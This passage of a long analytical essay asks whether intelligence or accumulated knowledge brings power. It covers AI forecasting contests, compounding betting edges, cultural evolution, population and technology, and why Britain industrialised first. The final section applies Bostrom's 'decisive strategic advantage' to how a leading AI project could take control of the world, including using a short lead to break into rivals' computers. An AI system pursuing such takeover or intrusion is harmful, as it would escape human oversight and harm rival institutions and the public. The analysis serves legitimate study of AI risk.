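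AI has made its most impressive advances in such fields. It recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. In October 2026, OpenAI published what it presented as solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to the weekly newsletter *AI #189*. Each took an average of about three hours of computing. If most of the solutions are correct, many open problems in mathematics needed only more reasoning to solve.

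In medicine, even excellent reasoning can't confirm some drug risks without a trial. Suppose a new drug damages the liver of one patient in 5,000. Researchers would have to give it to about 15,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A brilliant chemist might suspect the danger from the molecule's shape, but she would still need a trial to be sure, and trials are among the slow physical steps central to the bottleneck view.

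The boundary between the two kinds of field can move. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory. AI can now predict most shapes well from the protein's chemical sequence, because it extracted more information than anyone had before from over 100,000 shapes that biologists had already measured.

Noah Smith suspects that there are many regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, but which a machine could still use. On Noahpinion he calls them "cloud laws". His main example is language, which linguists never reduced to simple rules but AI models now handle fluently. He suggests that economics and turbulent air might follow cloud laws too. This is a reasonable hope, but some of these subjects may just be chaotic, and people will have to try predicting them to find out which.

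### The case for a low ceiling

In posts that Noahpinion quotes, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He thinks people picture it wrongly. He says raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower, and that at some point the ball is already very round. He accepts that individual people fall short of the limit and that machines think faster and remember more, but he says people can get most of the machines' advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers.

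There must be some limit to how well reasoning can predict, since no reasoner can extract more from the evidence than the evidence contains. But Chollet offers no measurement of how close people are to that limit, and the last improvements can be the valuable ones. ASML, for example, pays Zeiss for mirrors only slightly smoother than other very smooth mirrors. Raising a worker's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing a hundred-step job without a mistake from about 37% to about 90%.

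In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real tasks, such as chess, in which human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people. In many others, they expect the lowest achievable error to be high and people to be close to it already. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple software.

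Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied a similar idea to planning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule of thumb, but neither can predict a day next year much better than the seasonal average does. Barak and Edelman likewise expect a plan's success to depend less on processing power the further ahead it reaches, so that a machine with long-range plans would have little advantage over people who use AI for short-range tasks.

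They also pointed out that company heads and political leaders don't come from the top 0.1% in intelligence, but that is weak evidence, as the example of the four traits showed. Their argument from the weather is better, but it concerns how well a plan made today will work, and a planner can revise the plan every day.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, runs the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It selects ten professional forecasters who have excellent records on the site, and ten AI systems that did best on a separate set of questions. It then combines each group's forecasts into one. The AI team's score on a yes-or-no question is

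100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each score means when the professionals gave an event a 60% chance and it happened.

| Season | AI team's average score | AI team's forecast where the professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
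| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so either team may have been better. The professionals won 64% of the 99 questions, but the AI team often won by more. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by summer. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, whereas the AI systems had an hour and a half.

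The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI won on 5 September, with systems placing first, second and fifth and humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning program, laertes, in under 150 hours. Two weeks before the end, it had 660.6 points, 6% more than the leading human's 620.6 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

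The Cup result is less impressive than it sounds. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many take part only casually. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple programs came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Luck also affects the rankings, because the contest has only about fifty questions.

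A third test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer reliably tell several AI systems from superforecasters by their accuracy. But the institute had last questioned the superforecasters in 2024, so it had to compare answers to different questions and adjust for difficulty. Some questions come from betting markets, and forecasters can see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line*, a critique on a forecasting forum, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it.

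Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to news. The company says AI has not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. It also has a financial interest in that conclusion, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Metaculus's contest between teams is better evidence than either side's claims about ForecastBench, because both teams answered the same questions at about the same time.

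So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. AI caught up with the professional team in about a year and has not clearly passed it. If people are near the limit, progress should stall at about this level. The AI team gained only one point between spring and summer, but that could easily be chance, so progress may not have slowed. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. If AI is still level with them a year or two after that, the case that people are near the limit will be much stronger.

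Metaculus also ran a small experiment on extra reasoning. It entered each of eight AI models twice with the same instructions, once set to reason normally and once set to reason for longer. The version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight pairs. This suggests that extra reasoning was still improving forecasts, at least for these models, none of which made the top ten. In the summer, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten, which suggests that billions of copies would not necessarily be wise just because there are so many of them.

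Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI still has worse judgement than people and makes up for it with diligence. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He says it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. If he is right, AI has caught up partly by gathering more of the available facts, which human forecasters could also have done with more time.

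These contests don't test Barak and Edelman's claim about long-range strategy, because nearly all the questions resolve within a few months. Decision-makers also need answers to conditional questions, such as how a tax cut would affect unemployment. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that researchers are working on a new test.

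### What a small edge is worth

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecaster who is only slightly better than everyone else may become very rich. Suppose a bettor wins 52% of the time at even odds. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her money she should stake each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, the share is her chance of winning minus her chance of losing, here 4%. Her money then typically grows by a factor of

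e^(n × [0.52 × ln 1.04 + 0.48 × ln 0.96]) = e^(0.0008n)

after n bets. That is about 1.08 after 100 bets and about 3,000 after 10,000.

| Chance of winning | Share staked | Typical multiple after 100 bets | Typical multiple after 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 1.02 | 7 |
| 52% | 4% | 1.08 | 3,000 |
| 53% | 6% | 1.20 | 66 million |

These are median results, and the averages are much higher because a few bettors are extremely lucky. After 100 bets, a bettor who wins 52% of the time has only a slightly better than even chance of being ahead, so an observer could hardly tell her from someone who is guessing. After 10,000 bets, she has about a 98% chance of being ahead.

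The calculation assumes that the bets are independent. Ten bets that all depend on the same election are in effect one large bet. It also assumes that she can stake as much as she likes without changing the odds. If she starts with $1,000, she will typically be staking about $120,000 at a time by the end. A fee of four cents on each dollar staked would wipe out her advantage.

One of Preseen's founders came close to this ideal for a while. He used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American betting market. At even odds and a 52% chance of winning, that would typically take about 13,650 bets, or 64 a day, so his edge was probably larger. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could do it again, he said no, because his system had already taken the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

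*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, explains that buying an underpriced share pushes up its price, so the profit disappears as people take it. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder predicts that AI will soon dominate sites like Kalshi. If that happens, an AI will have to forecast better than other AIs, not just better than humans, to make much money there.

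Short-term trading in the largest share and currency markets comes closest to meeting all the conditions, although competition is fierce. Insurers, banks that screen card payments for fraud, and companies that place online advertisements also make huge numbers of similar decisions and soon learn how they turned out. The outcomes are mostly independent, except when a hurricane hits thousands of insured houses at once. Few people found more than a handful of companies, and governments rarely repeat a war or a treaty, so a 52% chance of being right is hardly better for them than a coin toss.

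### Steering and experimenting

An agent doesn't always need to forecast events to get what it wants. It is easy to predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur at chess, even though nobody can predict his next twenty moves. Yudkowsky and Soares add in their supplement that he would probably still win if he started without a rook. He can respond to each of the amateur's moves as it comes, so he doesn't need to predict them.

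Frequent correction can keep errors small even in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every two days and someone measures and corrects it once a day, it grows by only about 41% between corrections. Frequent correction also lets a pilot land in gusty wind without a forecast of each gust, and lets engineers keep a power grid stable without knowing who will switch on a kettle.

This works only for someone who can observe the system often and has enough control to correct it. Pilots, grid engineers, and the operators of chemical plants and large websites can do both. Meteorologists can observe the atmosphere but can't control it. Central bankers can influence an economy, but with a long delay and incomplete figures. In a contest, the opponent steers too, and Barak and Edelman expect people with good AI tools to steer well enough to compete.

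A machine can also do without a good forecast if it can try many things cheaply. Suppose one change in fifty improves a company's product by 1%, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A company that tests 100 changes a year will find about two improvements and gain 2%. If AI lets it test 1,000, it will find about 20 and gain 22%. If better judgement also made each change it picked twice as likely to work, it would find about 40 and gain 49%. Online shops can already run experiments on this scale, since each takes a few days and costs almost nothing. An apple breeder, however good his ideas, has to wait years for a new tree to bear fruit.

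## What history shows about knowledge, institutions and compounding

Humans improved their tools by trial and error for hundreds of thousands of years and have since reached the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. People often cite the rise of humans as the best evidence that intelligence brings power. But humans are also the only animals that pass on a large and growing stock of knowledge, so the same history can support the opposing view that power comes from accumulated knowledge.

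### What changed in the brain

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works rather than its size, because evolution could have enlarged an ape's brain fairly quickly if size had been enough. He concludes that a very large gain in ability didn't need a hundredfold increase in hardware.

He also argues from energy use. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking were worth little, natural selection would have favored saving that energy over using it to think more, and brains would have shrunk. Instead our ancestors' brains grew for millions of years, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

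This is a good argument that bigger brains were worth having, but it doesn't show how they helped. If they helped mainly by letting children learn more from adults, the growth of the brain is as much evidence for the value of culture as for the value of reasoning. Yudkowsky considers the objection that language and writing may have been a one-time gain that cleverer minds could not repeat. He replies that people may have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. He also doubts that chimpanzees who could copy skills this way would understand linear algebra even after a million years.

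He is probably right about the chimpanzees, so some change in the brain was necessary. But people had brains about as large as ours well over 100,000 years ago, and farming began only about 10,000 years ago. Most of the progress from stone tools to spacecraft therefore came after human brains had reached about their present size.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether humans start life with more general intelligence than apes or with a special talent for learning from others. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or reaching it with a stick. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a puzzle.

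On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%. If humans had more of every mental ability, the children should have led on both.

The social tests may have favoured the children, because the tester was always human and the children had been talking for about a year. A larger limitation is that the study stops at age two and a half. Adults are also far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, either because they have learned from others or because their general ability takes longer to develop. The result is therefore good evidence that social learning comes first, but weaker evidence that it explains adults' advantage in physical reasoning.

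### Stranded explorers

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that accumulated culture explains most of human success. In an article by the research organisation CIFAR, he says that intelligence is not even the most important factor. One of his favourite examples is Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition from England to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped its two ships off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and Franklin and all 128 of his men died, although Inuit families had lived in the region for centuries.

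Slate Star Codex (2019), in a review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), points out that explorers like these were strong young men, often chosen for their intelligence and education, with no children or old people to feed. But they didn't know, for example, how to find the snow-covered holes in the ice where seals come up to breathe.

A lack of local knowledge may not fully explain the deaths of Franklin's men. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists lead poisoning, botulism and scurvy among the proposed explanations, and sick men would have struggled to hunt however much they knew. More than a hundred people arriving at once would also have needed far more seals than a few families do.

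Robert Burke and his deputy, William Wills, set out to cross Australia in 1860 and died beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare safely but the explorers did not. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that the explorers had modern equipment and had spent a long time in the desert, but still did not know enough to survive there.

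Some of this knowledge is hard to work out even with plenty of time. Bitter manioc, a root that people eat in the Amazon, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that small amounts do harm only over the long term and that nobody can taste them. A clever newcomer might skip half the washing and toasting that remove the cyanide, feel fine and conclude that those steps were unnecessary. Custom protected people better than individual reasoning did, although a modern chemist could quickly test whether the steps were needed.

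Outsiders could learn such things if they asked. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two years surveying the Arctic and learned from the Inuit how to eat and travel there. According to *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010), he credited them with his success in reaching the South Pole in 1911. Amundsen could not have invented in two years what the Inuit had built up over centuries, but he learned enough of it to beat his British rival, Robert Scott. Intelligence seems to help people much more in learning existing knowledge than in doing without it.

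### Geniuses and butterflies

Henrich makes the same point with an imaginary example, which Farnam Street's *Being Smart is Not Enough* retells. In a large population of "geniuses", one person in ten invents a tool without help, but each has only one friend to learn from. In a large population of "butterflies", only one in a thousand invents it, but each has ten friends. A friend who has the tool passes it on half the time.

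Let p be the chance of inventing the tool alone, n the number of friends and x the share of people who have it. Any one friend has the tool and passes it on with a chance of x/2, so nobody passes it on with a chance of (1 − x/2)^n. People get the tool by inventing it or, failing that, by learning from at least one friend. The share therefore settles where

x = p + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − x/2)^n]

For the geniuses this becomes x = 0.1 + 0.45x, so x is 18%. For the butterflies it is 99.9%.

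It takes time to reach these levels. Suppose that nobody has the tool at first and that each generation learns from the one before:

| Generation | Geniuses who have the tool | Butterflies who have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 14% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 52% |
| 6 | 18.0% | 95% |
| 8 | 18.2% | 99.9% |

The geniuses are ahead for four generations. They then fall behind because each genius who has the tool passes it on to an average of half a person, while each butterfly who has it passes it on to about five at first. As in Fermi's reactor, growth takes off only when this average is above one.

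Henrich chose numbers that make sociability look decisive. If the geniuses had three friends each instead of one, about 81% of them would end up with the tool. With ten friends each, 93% would have it by the third generation, compared with only 3% of the butterflies. The butterflies' advantage also requires a large population. In a band of 100 butterflies, the chance that anyone invents the tool in a given generation is under 10%, so it would typically take many generations to appear.

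In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple computer programs build virtual objects. People's reasoning made a real difference to how much they invented, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected. One likely reason is that when everyone can see everyone else's work, they all copy the same early success and stop looking for alternatives.

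Real inventions also depend on the ideas already in circulation. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, note that several people independently came up with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, and take this as evidence that networks matter more than lone geniuses. Calculus didn't depend on Newton alone, since Leibniz also developed it. But Leibniz was unusually able too, so the example doesn't show that calculus needed no unusual ability.

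### Tasmania

If knowledge depends on having enough people to learn from, a small isolated group should lose some of it. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas separated it from Australia. He wrote that the islanders probably lost bone tools, warm clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs over about 8,000 years.

He starts from the fact that most learners end up a little worse than the expert they copy. A few end up better, and the next generation copies the best of them. In his model, average skill changes each generation by

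−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α is how much a typical copy loses, β is how much copies vary and N is the number of learners. If α is eight times β, a group needs about 1,700 learners to keep the skill. If it is nine times β, the group needs about 4,500. Estimates of Tasmania's population before colonisation often lie in the low thousands, so on these numbers the islanders might have kept simple skills and lost difficult ones.

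But nobody has measured α or β for a tool such as the boomerang. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and their colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that models of this kind work only under implausible conditions and don't fit the archaeological record. They give more of the evidence in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*. For example, Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food took less work. Europeans also wrote many of their descriptions while colonists were killing and deporting the islanders, so their lists of missing tools may be unreliable. Tasmania is a plausible example of lost knowledge, but the evidence is too doubtful to support the argument by itself.

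### Population and technology over the long run

Michael Kremer, whose theory of weak links came up earlier, applied a similar idea to the whole world. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. He also assumes that, for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer people. Putting the two together gives

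growth rate of population = constant × population

Suppose the constant in Kremer's model is set so that a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year. The first doubling would take 500 years and each later one half as long as the last, so growth would become infinite after 1,000 years. Growth also becomes infinite in a finite time for self-improving machines when r is above 1, but in Kremer's model this happens without anyone becoming more intelligent.

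His figures broadly fit the model. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% between the years 1 and 1600. Growth reached about 2% in the 1960s and then slowed, because richer people had fewer children.

Kremer also used the end of the ice age as a natural experiment. Melting ice raised the seas around 10,000 BC and nearly ended contact between five regions. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have had the best technology and the densest population by 1500.

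| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | none |

The larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology was. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, and the Americas were ahead of Australia. The people of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

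Those odds make the test look stronger than it is. The regions also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame, and any of these could produce the same order. And the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. Still, the comparison is hard to explain if technology advances at the same speed regardless of population.

The population figures are a more serious problem. Kremer took most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls most of the atlas's estimates for individual countries before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the rising curve they expected. Using their numbers to show that population followed such a curve is therefore partly circular.

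Ben Garfinkel, who studies the long-term risks of AI, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. In response, AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. But he pointed out that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that a single jump doesn't explain this well.

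David Roodman, who has built his own model, replied in the same discussion that the growth rate can rise as the economy gets larger without rising in proportion. He estimates that doubling the world economy has raised its growth rate by a factor of about 1.5, whereas Kremer's rule would double it. Even this weaker relation leads to infinite growth if it continues. So there is a reasonable case for some acceleration but a poor one for Kremer's exact rule.

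Kremer sees limits to what population size can explain. He remarks that Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because Belgium's skills and institutions let it use what others had invented. He also thinks institutions may explain most differences in research between countries at any one time.

### Why Britain industrialised first

China had more people than Britain in 1750 and had led the world in technology for centuries, so population can't explain where the Industrial Revolution began. Economic historians have proposed at least three explanations: new ideas, skilled craftsmen and legal protection for inventions. James Watt's steam engine involved all three. Watt, a Scottish instrument-maker, had the idea of cooling the steam in a separate chamber in 1765. He could not make a good full-sized engine until about ten years later, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson found a way to bore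 cylinders accurately. Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, wanted legal protection for the invention, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, puts most weight on ideas. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People had often found useful techniques by luck, but couldn't improve them much without understanding them. In eighteenth-century Europe, scientific societies, journals and encyclopaedias made it easier to find out what others knew. Craftsmen and scientists could then learn from each other, so one discovery led to others.

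Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested part of this theory in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015). They counted subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work, in each French city. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once France began to industrialise. More literate cities were richer at the start, but literacy didn't predict growth. French firms surveyed in the 1840s were also more productive in areas with more subscribers, especially in industries where technology was changing fast.

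Subscribers needed money as well as curiosity, so the figures may partly reflect wealth or an ambitious middle class. Squicciarini and Voigtländer tried to control for this, but they could not rule it out because encyclopaedias were not distributed among cities at random. We also cannot tell from a subscription whether the subscriber was clever or merely well informed.

Mokyr has since studied the role of skilled workers with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, they compared the 41 counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. Textile manufacturing grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful. Literacy, access to capital and closeness to coal didn't help predict this growth. They think cheap coal mattered earlier, by supporting the metal trades in which generations of watchmakers and iron founders learned their craft.

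The French and English studies agree more than they seem to. In both, average schooling predicted little, while the presence of a fairly small group of people with unusual knowledge predicted a lot. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda explain which counties adopted the new machines but not where the ideas came from. Much of what the artisans knew was tacit, and other European countries tried hard to recruit them.

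In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that a change in institutions made property safer in England. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament could stop the king from seizing property or defaulting on his debts. This seems to have made lenders more willing to lend to the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% by the late 1730s.

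But changes in public debt don't necessarily extend to private investment. The economic historian Gregory Clark studied returns on English land and private loans from 1540 to 1800 and found no clear change after 1688. Property was apparently safe enough for most investors before then. The Dutch had secure property and low interest rates before England did, but they didn't industrialise first.

In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared cities and countries between 1500 and 1850 and found that most of Western Europe's extra growth took place in countries that traded across the Atlantic. Growth was strongest where the monarch was already fairly weak, as in England and the Netherlands. They argue that merchants there grew rich enough to demand better protection for their property. Merchants gained less power in Spain and Portugal, where the crown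 controlled more of the trade.

In an earlier paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), the same three economists tried to measure the effect of institutions worldwide, using the death rates of early European settlers in 64 former colonies. Many settlers stayed in colonies where few of them died and set up courts and property rights for themselves, while colonisers tended to set up systems for extracting wealth where disease killed most settlers. The economists concluded that institutions explain about three-quarters of the income differences between former colonies.

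That figure is probably too high. The economist David Albouy found that 36 of the 64 countries were assigned death rates from other countries. Guinnane lists the paper among those that rely on the doubtful population atlas. Settlers who stayed also brought their education as well as their laws, so the study can't fully separate the effects of institutions from those of knowledge.

None of these studies measures reasoning ability, and nobody has good evidence that the British became more intelligent in the eighteenth century. Instead, people seem to have known more, and to have been able to share their knowledge more easily and profit from it more safely. Institutions can also hold knowledge back, as when Watt used his patent to stop rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower from selling better engines.

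### One people, two systems

Countries that split in two give a cleaner test, because the people on each side start out with similar abilities and knowledge. When the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea in 1945, the north had most of the heavy industry. The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, now estimates that income per person in the North is about a thirtieth of the South's. This figure is rough because the North publishes few statistics, but the gap is enormous on any estimate.

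A lack of talent doesn't explain the gap between North and South Korea. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, North Korea came fourth in both 2015 and 2019, one place behind South Korea. A few brilliant teenagers don't represent a whole population, and decades of hunger may well have lowered average ability in the North, but that decline would be a result of the North's system.

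Comparing North and South Korea doesn't show which institutions matter. South Korea was a dictatorship for most of its years of fastest growth, and its government directed much of the investment. But its firms could keep profits, had to sell abroad and were free to buy foreign technology. The North's isolation cut it off from most of what the rest of the world was learning, so its institutions did part of their damage by restricting knowledge.

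The gap between East and West Germany was smaller. The German government puts eastern output per person at 43% of the western level in 1990, just after the Berlin Wall fell, and at 75% in 2018. The East's rapid gain came partly from large transfers of western money, and partly from new laws, new owners and access to western technology.

The German comparison has flaws too. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann found that the two parts already differed in several ways before the Second World War. The Soviet Union took many eastern factories as reparations, and about a fifth of the population moved west before the Wall went up in 1961. Those who left differed from those who stayed. All this may account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain why East German workers produced so much less than West Germans a generation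 later.

### Soviet science and the Soviet economy

The Soviet Union had plenty of intelligence and knowledge. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. By the 1980s it had the largest scientific workforce in the world, according to Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science. Yet Angus Maddison estimated that its output per person in 1989 was about a third of America's.

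Russia started out much poorer and lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, so not all of the gap was due to bad institutions. But poverty and war don't explain why its science was better than its consumer goods. In *Lonely Ideas* (2013), Graham describes how Russians repeatedly made discoveries that foreigners turned into businesses. For example, the Soviet physicists Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, but American companies built most of the early laser industry.

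The economist Joseph Berliner attributed much of Soviet factories' slowness to adopt new technology to the way the state paid their managers. A manager earned a bonus for meeting the year's output target. If he stopped production to install a better machine, he might miss the target, and if the machine worked, the planners would raise the next year's target. No competitor could put him out of business for keeping the old machine. A cleverer manager would have seen even more reason not to install the new one.

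In 1939, while helping a Soviet plywood factory use its machines better, Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for making the most of limited resources. A planned economy needed such a method, but Soviet officials largely ignored it for almost two decades. Western economists and mathematicians developed it independently in the 1940s, and oil refineries were soon using it to plan production.

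Soviet institutions worked much better for rockets and weapons, where the leadership knew what it wanted and could see whether it had succeeded. The same institutions could also damage science. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists lost years of work.

### Which of these would carry over to machines?

Knowledge compounded over the last 10,000 years because it helped feed more people, who then added to it. It also made individuals more capable. A person who can read and use algebra can solve problems that a cleverer hunter could not. But the brains people were born with hardly changed, so, as Yudkowsky objected to Hanson, this history can't show what happens when a mind redesigns itself.

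Institutions compounded less reliably. Henrich told Dwarkesh Patel that they are products of many groups trying different ways to govern people, which makes them a kind of accumulated knowledge. Unlike knowledge of how to make steel, they can get worse in a few years, as in North Korea, and are very hard for other countries to copy. In these cases, institutions mainly determined how much of the available knowledge people kept, shared and used.

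Machines that share what they learn would strengthen the part of the argument that history supports best. Suppose that one machine in a thousand makes a discovery, that each can learn from a thousand others, and that copying always succeeds, rather than half the time as Henrich assumed. By his formula, 63% of the machines would have the discovery in the second round and nearly all of them in the third. Henrich's butterflies needed eight rounds to reach 99.9%. A round might last a day for machines, compared with perhaps 25 years for people.

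But once nearly everyone has each discovery, better sharing can't spread discoveries much further. Progress then depends on how often someone finds something new, and both the number of searchers and their individual ability affect that rate. Derex and Boyd's experiment suggests that machines might discover more if they didn't share everything at once.

The lesson about institutions also applies to machines, at least where they depend on people. A model that proves hundreds of theorems could be in much the same position as Soviet physicists if firms have no reason to use its ideas or aren't allowed to try them. But within a company, the owners can change how a million copies of a model divide their work by rewriting their instructions, whereas East Germans had to wait forty years for new rules.

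Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that whether such a company could keep its discoveries secret without falling behind would depend on its share of the world's research. If its machines did 1% of that research, cutting itself off would put it in Tasmania's position. If they did more than everyone else combined, it would be more like the Old World, and its rivals would have more to lose from the separation.

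## When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom said a project would have a "decisive strategic advantage" if it got far enough ahead, in technology and other resources, to take control of the whole world. To do that, a project needs a large lead and some way of turning it into force or wealth, and it must act before its rivals copy what it has or combine against it. Bostrom thought much depends on how long machines take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If they take days, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts, whereas decades would give others time to catch up. He thought a change that took months could go either way.

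### What four months are worth

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one four months behind the other, and a single number can measure the ability of their AI systems. If ability doubles every four months, the leader's level is always twice the follower's, although the absolute gap keeps growing.

If growth speeds up, the same four months become more valuable. Suppose ability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. When the leader is m months from T, the follower is m + 4 months from its own infinite date, so

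leader's level ÷ follower's level = (m + 4)/m

The ratio is 1.5 when the leader is eight months from T and 5 when the leader is one month away. Because no real quantity can become infinite, the table also includes a ceiling, which the leader reaches one month before T.

| Date | Leader's level | Follower's level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months before T | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months before | 6 | 3 | 2 |
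| 2 months before | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 month before | 24 (ceiling) | 4.8 | 5 |
| T | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 month after | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 months after | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 months after | 24 | 24 (ceiling) | 1 |

In this example, the leader is at least three times as able as the follower for only three months. Three months might be enough to break into a rival's computers, but probably not to build an army. The leader would keep any money, factories or territory it had gained, even after the follower caught up.

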